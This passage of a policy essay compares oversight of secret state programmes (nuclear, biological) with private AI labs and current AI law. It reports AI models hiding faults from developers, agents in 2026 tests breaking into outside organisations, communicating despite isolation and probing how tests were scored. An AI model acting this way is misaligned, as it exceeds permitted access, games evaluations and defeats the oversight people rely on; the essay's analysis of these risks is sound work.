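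The number of reviewers matters as well. If each reviewer has an independent chance p of catching a fault, the chance that n reviewers all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault, 30 reviewers will all miss it about 21 per cent of the time, and 300 will almost never all miss it. Real reviewers are not independent, though. People who read the same internal documents and answer to the same director tend to miss the same things, so adding ten insiders usually helps less than adding ten outsiders.

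The Manhattan Project had a near miss of this sort. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant handled tanks of uranium solution without knowing that it could be dangerous. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never hold enough to cause trouble. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction that can kill people nearby. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, noticed the problem, and the Army let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's staff. Feynman liked a good story and told this one decades later, but if his account is accurate, compartmentalisation created the danger and the Army removed it by relaxing the rules.

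### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this worry to AI in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after a lab first had it. He expects the first developer of AGI to keep quiet for longer, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might shut them down.

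If AI were developed in secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies cost too much. They could invite outside experts, but each one might leak information, so Kokotajlo expects them to invite few.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of alignment failure. In the milder kind, the system does something its developers didn't intend but doesn't try to stop them from finding and fixing the fault. In the other, it tries to hide the fault. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He compares this with rocketry, where SpaceX's engineers have good simulations and well-tested physics, yet their new rockets still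 blow up. The engineers then find the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training produces a system's goals, and they may not get another attempt.

Kokotajlo writes mainly about a private company that has told the president about its secret project, so his argument counts against secrecy under either kind of owner. But he thinks the state's involvement would make the secret easier to keep. A president who already knows about the project is likely to treat an employee who exposes it as a traitor, whereas one who first learns of it from the employee might shut the project down. In a nationalised programme, the president would know from the start.

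He proposes that labs publish the scores of their best internal systems and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Labs would also publish a *safety case*, a document arguing that the system is acceptably safe, and let their employees criticise it in public. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. The numbers are guesses, and he says he is less sure of these particular policies than of the danger.

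### The case for secrecy

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make AI more dangerous, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives reasons one might believe this. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks, which leaves less of the time that Aschenbrenner hoped a leader could spend on safety. Safety measures may also make a system weaker or slower, perhaps a hundred times slower in Bostrom's example, and only a developer well ahead of the others could accept that.

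Bostrom also sees a benefit in involving outsiders, who can correct developers' optimism about safety. Developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because a system that can't do a task fails visibly, while an unsafe one may seem fine until it causes harm. He thinks outsiders may be more willing than developers to spend time on safety, since everybody benefits from it.

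He treats different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques and risk analyses seems to him "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Sharing source code is more dangerous late in the race. Publishing what a system can do helps society prepare but may spur rivals on. It would also help a government see when to take over a lab.

Bostrom and Kokotajlo both want outsiders to work on safety without receiving everything needed to copy the system. They disagree about disclosing its capabilities. Kokotajlo changed his mind on this because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects China to discover the secret anyway, as Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project while it was kept from Congress. That reasoning is weaker for other American labs and developers of freely available models. They have no spy service, so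 an announcement might tell them something new, and such information can worsen a race.

Bostrom's compromise would be hard for a military programme to follow. A useful account of how a safeguard failed usually reveals what the system did to get past it, so an officer responsible for protecting the capability has a reason to classify the safety finding as well.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

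Secret groups can find dangerous errors, and the best-known example is from Los Alamos. During the war, some physicists there wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse and release energy. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere around the world.

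Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller worked through the problem in the Los Alamos National Laboratory report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the ratio of energy lost to energy produced in heated air. A fire can spread only if this ratio falls below 1. Where the physics was uncertain, the paper used the more dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen reacts far more readily than expected. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, mainly because electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. The margin shrank to low single figures at the highest temperatures, but reaching those would have required a bomb far larger than any then planned, and a further effect would have drained energy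 from the reaction before it got far.

The secret 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" said that the complexity of its argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Such doubts may be easier to admit in a secret report, since no newspaper or opposing lawyer will quote it. A company that expects lawsuits has some reason to keep them out of its files.

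The case is good evidence that a closed group can take a catastrophic risk seriously, but LA-602 dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data that it is unclear whether the scientists used exactly the same reasoning before that test. He has found a reference to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen the report itself. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

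Two outsiders with mistaken fears probably also made the experts check their answer more thoroughly. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who admitted knowing little about nuclear reactions, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He thought the case for taking even a tiny risk of that looked very weak to an outsider. His letter reached General Groves, and Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted LA-602, though he has no proof. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H.C. Dudley, raised the question again in a magazine. Other physicists were scornful, but his challenge seems to have led two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to publish a fuller analysis in 1979, which concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

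No accident happened in this case, so secrecy didn't cause one. The case may apply only partly to AI, because the Los Alamos physicists could calculate the relevant forces from well-understood theory, while alignment researchers can't yet do anything similar for a model's goals.

### The Castle Bravo test

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows why this matters for unlikely disasters. If A means that the safety argument is sound, then

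P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a team calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possible mistake, so checking the argument does more good than refining the estimate.

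One example comes from Los Alamos, eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says 5 to 6), but it produced 15. They had neglected lithium-7, which made up a large part of the fuel and contributed most of the energy.

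Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), estimates that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 American military personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*.

The official history complicates the familiar story. It says that eleven days before the test, the designers told the scientists in charge that the device could produce at most 15 megatons, and that safety plans should allow for that yield. It also says that the high yield made the fallout worse, but a device of the expected size would still have contaminated the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet, who wrote it, had reason to sympathise with the people who ran the test, since Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department. But they criticise the task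 force for leaving about 400 people on Ailuk Atoll when it had ships available to move them and expected them to receive several times the normal radiation limit for its own staff.

Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the bomb's designers wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in its fuel would not react. Outside physicists might have questioned this assumption, but they never had the chance because the fuel was a weapons secret. Nobody can say whether they would have caught the error.

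Secrecy added to the danger for people at sea. The United States had published a "Danger Area" around the nuclear test site, mainly to keep foreign ships from measuring the yields, but a sailor could reasonably have taken it as the limit of the hazard. Dangerous fallout could extend 500 miles downwind. A Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, was about 25 miles outside the area when the ash fell on it. Search aircraft had missed it before the test, and the task force learned what had happened only when the story broke in the press on 16 March, two days after the boat reached port. All 23 crew were exposed, and the radio operator died that September. American military doctors blamed his medical treatment more than the radiation.

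Officials also hid what had gone wrong. On 31 March the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, told the public that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. Nine days later the task force told his headquarters that the forecast had been nearly right, and its weather officers complained that he had made them look bad. The correction stayed in the programme's files. Kunkle and Ristvet call the wind story perhaps the most enduring part of the Bravo legend. The doctors who then studied the exposed islanders had orders to discuss their project only with people who had a "need to know", according to a press account held by the National Security Archive.

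### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet state went further and hid whole accidents. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the southern Urals, after its cooling system failed and the waste heated up and dried out. The chemical explosion released roughly 20 million curies of radioactivity, about a tenth of which drifted over farmland and villages. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people over the next two years, often without telling them why. The disaster is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the plant's own city was secret.

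The first detailed public report in the West of the 1957 Soviet nuclear accident came in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed it as rubbish. In *Analysis of the 1957–1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), John Trabalka and two colleagues at Oak Ridge reconstructed much of the accident from Soviet papers on contaminated lakes and from the disappearance of villages from later maps. Moscow admitted the explosion in 1989. CIA files released in 1977 show that the agency had also kept quiet, having received reports of an accident years before.

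Poor cooling and the rush to make plutonium explain the explosion better than secrecy does. But secrecy hid the explosion, and probably made its effects worse for villagers who went on eating contaminated food. It also kept engineers elsewhere from learning of the danger. The Americans stored similar waste in tanks at Hanford in Washington State, and for decades they had no proper account of how such a tank could explode.

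An anthrax outbreak that began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in early April 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and their concealment of the cause interfered with medical care. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military microbiology centre. Livestock had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, so the team concluded that spores, possibly less than a gram, had escaped from the centre that day.

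The secret police confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which later helped to show that the victims had inhaled the spores. The cover-up misled even Meselson, a leading expert, who found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. Secrecy didn't release the spores, but doctors took about a week to identify the disease, and a prompt warning from the base could have let them start the right treatment earlier. Because the biological weapons programme broke a treaty, it also had to be secret, which ruled out outside inspection that might have found a fault at the centre.

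These cases come from nuclear and biological programmes, two of them in a dictatorship, and historians know only about cover-ups that eventually failed. Companies have concealed dangers too. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their products caused cancer. But scientists could study smokers without the companies' permission, whereas nobody outside the programme could examine the tank at Mayak.

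### What labs keep inside

When a lab uses an AI model only internally, outsiders have little chance to find its errors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, discusses this problem. Most rules and public scrutiny begin when a company releases a product, but a lab may get the greatest use from a new model before then, by having it write code and help build its successor. A misaligned model could interfere with that work without any customer or independent researcher seeing it. The lab could also gain a great deal of power without the public knowing. The report recommends internal tests, limits on who may use the model and for what, and disclosure of key facts to selected outsiders, including the government.

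The case for private labs is weaker when they also work in secret. A company that trains a very capable model, keeps it for its own researchers and discloses nothing about it has most of the faults of a classified programme. The main difference is that the company's secret gets out more easily, because its employees can move to competitors and it eventually has to show the public something if it wants revenue.

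### How the 2026 incidents became public

In one of the most serious known incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

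OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. A developer trying to fix the problem needs to know this, because locking up the answers would not have removed the main motive.

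METR could do this only because OpenAI gave it access, which OpenAI could have refused. Still, other labs can now check their own tests for the same faults, and critics have evidence beyond the company's own statements.

Anthropic was slower to disclose some of its own cases. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, about three months or more after the earliest break-in in April, according to Anadolu Agency in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI also waited until late September to disclose that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). But it reported the 20 September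 fault in its training, and the pause that followed, within five days.

The companies disclosed embarrassing failures in some detail while regulators and competitors were watching them closely. But they chose when to do so, and outsiders cannot tell how many smaller incidents they have kept secret.

### What a classified programme could disclose

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification in the United States, forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment or to conceal a mistake or a violation of the law. But it lets them classify the capabilities and weaknesses of systems that matter to national security if disclosure could cause damage. An account of how military AI agents escaped a test would describe both, so an official could classify nearly all of it without breaking the rule, even if he was also glad to avoid the embarrassment.

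The programme could still have investigated properly by giving METR's staff clearances, showing them the records and acting on their findings. It could also have warned the labs in private. Legal limits on who may oversee classified work would have affected how independent the review was. The public would probably have seen a short summary at most, and researchers without clearances could not have checked the agents' motives or looked for the same fault in other models. Officials could have declassified the report if they thought the benefit was worth it, but probably against the advice of the people guarding the capability.

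Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems, so it could have announced the break-in whoever was responsible. But it might never have learned who that was. If an agency had recognised its own agents' work and stayed silent, investigators would have kept looking, and during an AI race with China they might well have blamed the wrong party.

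## Who can inspect a programme and stop it

People who learn about a dangerous fault can do little about it unless they can make the developer act. After the Hugging Face break-in, a judge could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records, and a Senate committee could have made Altman testify in public. If an intelligence agency had run the same test, few people with such powers would have been cleared to know about it, and some of those few would have answered to the same president as the agency.

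The table gives a rough comparison of what outsiders can see and do in the United States, and how fast.

| Who | Private frontier lab | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Can subpoena records and executives within weeks, but needs months or years to pass a law | Some committees, or only their leaders, get secret briefings; Congress can withhold money, usually once a year |
| Courts | Can read internal records during a lawsuit and order a halt within days in an emergency | Can act only if somebody knows enough to sue; the government may withhold evidence |
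| Regulators | Receive safety reports, and can seek fines or court orders over months | Mostly have no authority over the programme |
| Auditors | See what the lab shows them and can only advise | Need clearances; inspectors general can investigate widely but only recommend |
| Press | Relies on leaks and disclosures, and can embarrass the lab within hours | Relies on sources who risk prison |
| Employees | See a good deal, and can report it, resign or join a competitor | See their own compartment and must complain through approved channels |
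| Customers and investors | See little, but can leave or sell within days | The agency is its own customer and has no shareholders |

### What binds the labs now

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models that only their own staff use. Employees who report such risks have some protection against retaliation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which was taking in that much about every 40 minutes in early 2026. The state can't use this law to license a model or halt its training.

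The law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A lab could probably argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face didn't qualify.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its own framework for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the promise applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. No fine against a frontier lab appears to have been made public. The dispute suggests a weakness in the law, because companies write the promises it holds them to and can keep them vague.

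New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has since passed laws to validate the auditors.

European officials have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union. It can demand documents, test a model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have fined a frontier lab so far, though four months is a short time for such a case. It can't stop a training run in Texas, though it can keep the resulting model off the European market.

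The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading labs for unfair or deceptive practices. It should be able to compel executives to testify and produce documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the FTC's power comes from consumer law, so it would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it had publicly said its model might be misaligned and then trained it anyway.

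### The White House Accord and its auditors

The federal government otherwise relies mostly on promises. The June 2026 executive order asks the labs for a month of access to new models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even 90 days would be a short time to investigate a model's goals.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants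 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to say whether the audits will find anything.

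The government doesn't appoint the auditor or specify a common way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A lab can presumably choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes. Financial auditing has the same problem even though laws govern it. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning about $52 million a year from the company.

A board committee also cannot always enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Employees and investors are often described as checks on a lab, but in this case they overrode the board's check on the chief executive.

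Some outside pressure on private labs works against caution. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A government project would probably not face such suits.

Congress could replace the promises with legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, describes a system in which a federal centre for AI standards would define acceptable risk and independent verifiers would monitor the most powerful models, reporting at least twice a year. Under the bill, an attorney general could also go to court over a model that a verifier considered too dangerous to release. If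 Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Laws that leave out the military

Most of these rules would not apply to a military programme. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them. The member states insisted on this because the EU treaties leave national security to them. A lab that sells the same model to the armed forces and the public must still comply with the Act for the civilian product, but a nationalised programme that never sold anything would have no such duties.

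Under the Constitution, American states can't regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky couldn't make Army bases and other federal sites obtain its air-pollution permits. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the next year to let states require these permits. It could also let states regulate federal AI programmes, though it seems unlikely to let California inspect a secret weapons laboratory.

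Federal rules on AI contain similar gaps. In comments on the government's use of AI, the Brennan Center, a civil liberties organisation, says that national security has "largely been exempted" from transparency measures. Faiza Patel of the same organisation notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that President Biden required security agencies to keep annual inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but not to publish them (Patel, 2025).

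### What Congress sees of a secret programme

The Pentagon runs some of its most sensitive work as *special access programmes*, which restrict information more tightly than a Top Secret clearance does. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees at least 30 days before starting one and report on it every year. If he decides that the full report would harm national security, he can waive it and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

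Intelligence agencies report to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Covert actions are secret operations abroad that the government doesn't intend to acknowledge, and in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notification of them to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the two committees. Training a model wouldn't normally be a covert action, but using one to sabotage a rival's data centre might be.

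A legislator who is briefed on a secret programme may not be able to do much with the information. In 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A senator briefed on an alignment failure under the same rules would need technical help even more.

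Congress has more leverage through its control of funding, provided it knows what it is funding. For much of the Second World War, it funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what the project was, and in 1944 the War Department told only a few congressional leaders. In 2003, after months of bad press, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But it let some of the research continue in secret for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts had moved to the National Security Agency.

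### After the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections have given Congress more reason to use its powers. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will chair the committees and decide whom to subpoena. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists Hegseth and Musk among the possible targets, so Congress could look more closely at both a military programme and at least one frontier lab. But the campaign was mainly about prices and corruption, and a member who investigates Hegseth may have little interest in how the Pentagon tests AI.

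Trump keeps his veto, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points out. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need many Republican votes to impose new limits on a programme over his veto. But a veto can't provide money, and a project that needed tens of billions of dollars would need an appropriation, which either chamber could refuse. A smaller programme hidden in existing secret budgets would be much harder to block.

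### Inspectors general, judges and whistleblowers

An inspector general is an official inside a department who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking there. With the right clearances, one could read far more of a secret programme's files than METR could read of OpenAI's, but could only recommend changes. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence matters, although he has to explain this to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

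Judges have more power than inspectors general, but they have to wait for a case and usually defer to the executive on national security. If a case arrives, the government can invoke the *state secrets privilege* to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger the country.

The Supreme Court set out the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the equipment. Families suing over an accident in a military AI programme might face the same refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, could use officials' own words as evidence in its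 dispute with the Pentagon.

Secret programmes have whistleblower channels. An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, held back a credible complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers said it didn't qualify as an urgent concern. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

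Three weeks may be too long if a model is already misbehaving. The legal definition of an urgent concern also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a manager could easily put a dispute about whether a model is aligned in that category.

### Deeks on the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI will make these weaknesses worse. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes national security policy as one black box, because classification hides it from the people who are supposed to oversee it. AI is another, because even its programmers often can't explain how a system reached its answer. When agencies use AI in classified decisions, outsiders can't see the decisions and officials can't fully understand them.

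If an AI system recommends a target that turns out to be a school, a government lawyer judging whether the strike was legal would want to know what data the system learned from. She may be unable to trace that data if a contractor trained the system. Legislators might not even know that AI was involved, and so wouldn't know that this was an incident to investigate. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks writes that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink in anyone, including officials acting in good faith.

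Her main remedy is a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled on the covert action statute. The president would have to approve such uses personally, according to the summary of her lecture in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). Agencies would have to report to Congress on how they use AI, and the law would ban AI from nuclear command and control. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, a review process across agencies, and an expert board with access to secrets. She hopes for some help from outsiders who already know part of what the government is doing, such as allies, states and technology companies.

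Patel thinks the metaphor is useful but doubts several of the remedies. The president can report a covert action to Congress because it is a distinct event, but a battlefield AI system may run all day, and somebody would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs to report. She also doubts that legislators would understand the reports, or that companies eager for military contracts would restrain their customer. Anthropic was an exception to her last point when it refused the Pentagon a few months later, but the Pentagon replaced the company with other suppliers.

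The Institute for Law & AI has published a stricter proposal. Congress would choose certain high-risk government uses, and agencies would need Congress's approval before deploying AI in them. This would give legislators a veto, whereas Deeks's proposal would mainly give them information. But the process would be slow, and a president who thought China was about to attack would probably look for a way round it.

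Deeks writes mostly about agencies that use AI, and her argument would change if an agency trained its own models. Officials would own the training data and the weights, so their lawyers and inspectors could examine material that a contractor might now refuse to show them. But technology companies, which she counts as an unofficial check, would have much less influence because the agency would no longer need their models.

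### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Even an inspector with full access may not want to find a problem. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. In the mid-1960s its experts revised an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident, and some of their estimates reached 45,000 deaths. The commission didn't publish the work until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its specialists said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Its managers had been reluctant to admit those doubts.

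Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons plants. The new regulator had no authority over the plants, and the agency that ran them continued to regulate most of its own safety. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst) calls the department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous-waste problem. Congress did not create an independent safety board for the plants until 1988, and the board can recommend changes but not order them.

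The history also counts against one of Deeks's proposals. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was an expert congressional committee with access to nuclear secrets, but many of its members were among the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

The Super Intelligence Force already combines similar jobs. Trump created it to keep America ahead in AI, and its members are also considering how to hold the labs liable for wrongdoing. Clayton's comparison with aviation is awkward here, because the Federal Aviation Administration once had to both promote and regulate air travel, and Congress removed the promotion role in 1996 after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Still, Clayton's conflict of interest is milder than it would be if he ran a lab.

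### Do governments obey their own rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) tested this with American pollution records, comparing public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal laws. The sample contained 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The study controlled for factors including facility size, past violations, local poverty, state and year.

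Their theory, in simplified form, is that a manager obeys a rule when

C < p × F + R

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and R is what the organisation loses in other ways, such as customers. A private firm can often pass C on in its prices, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. Regulators are also less willing to punish another part of government, so p is lower, and a public body with no competitors has a small R.

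| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
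| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some of the gaps look larger than they are. The 20 per cent increase in serious air violations, for example, is a difference of only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. Their evidence for weaker punishment comes mainly from the fines. Public operators may also have taken on harder jobs in ways the data don't show.

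Most of the public facilities belonged to cities and counties, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. None was secret, and inspectors could fine any of them. We can therefore infer little from the numbers about how a classified AI programme would behave, and nothing about how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe.

Konisky and Teodoro's theory applies to AI programmes better than their numbers do. They remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with a programme the president considered vital to the country's survival, and a fine would only move money from one public account to another. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies. He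 doesn't conclude that governments must privatise everything they run.

A private lab could become just as hard to punish if the armed forces came to rely on its model every day. A regulator who wanted to switch the model off would then have to argue with the Pentagon as well as the company.

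## How safely military and state operators run hazardous technology

If outsiders can rarely stop a secret programme, its safety depends mostly on how well the people inside it do their jobs. Armed forces have decades of experience with nuclear weapons, reactors and automated missiles, and some have handled them far more safely than others.

### Two theories of accidents

High-reliability theory came from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with few disasters. Its supporters think an organisation can prevent most accidents if its leaders put safety first, its staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and people close to a danger are allowed to act without waiting for orders. They also recommend redundancy, meaning backup equipment and people who check one another's work.

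The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In his terms, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators didn't expect and can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its operators were.

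The theories disagree most about redundancy. Suppose a bomb has n safety devices, each of which fails in a plane crash with probability p, and c is the probability that the crash disables all of them at once. Then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × p^n

If four safety devices each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single cause disables them all, the risk rises to about 1 in 100, and adding a fifth device hardly helps. Safety features can also cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

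Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories. They argue that the high-reliability researchers studied fairly simple systems with plenty of slack. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake, and a carrier captain in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can make a system simpler or loosen the connections between its parts.

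### Sagan's search for near-accidents

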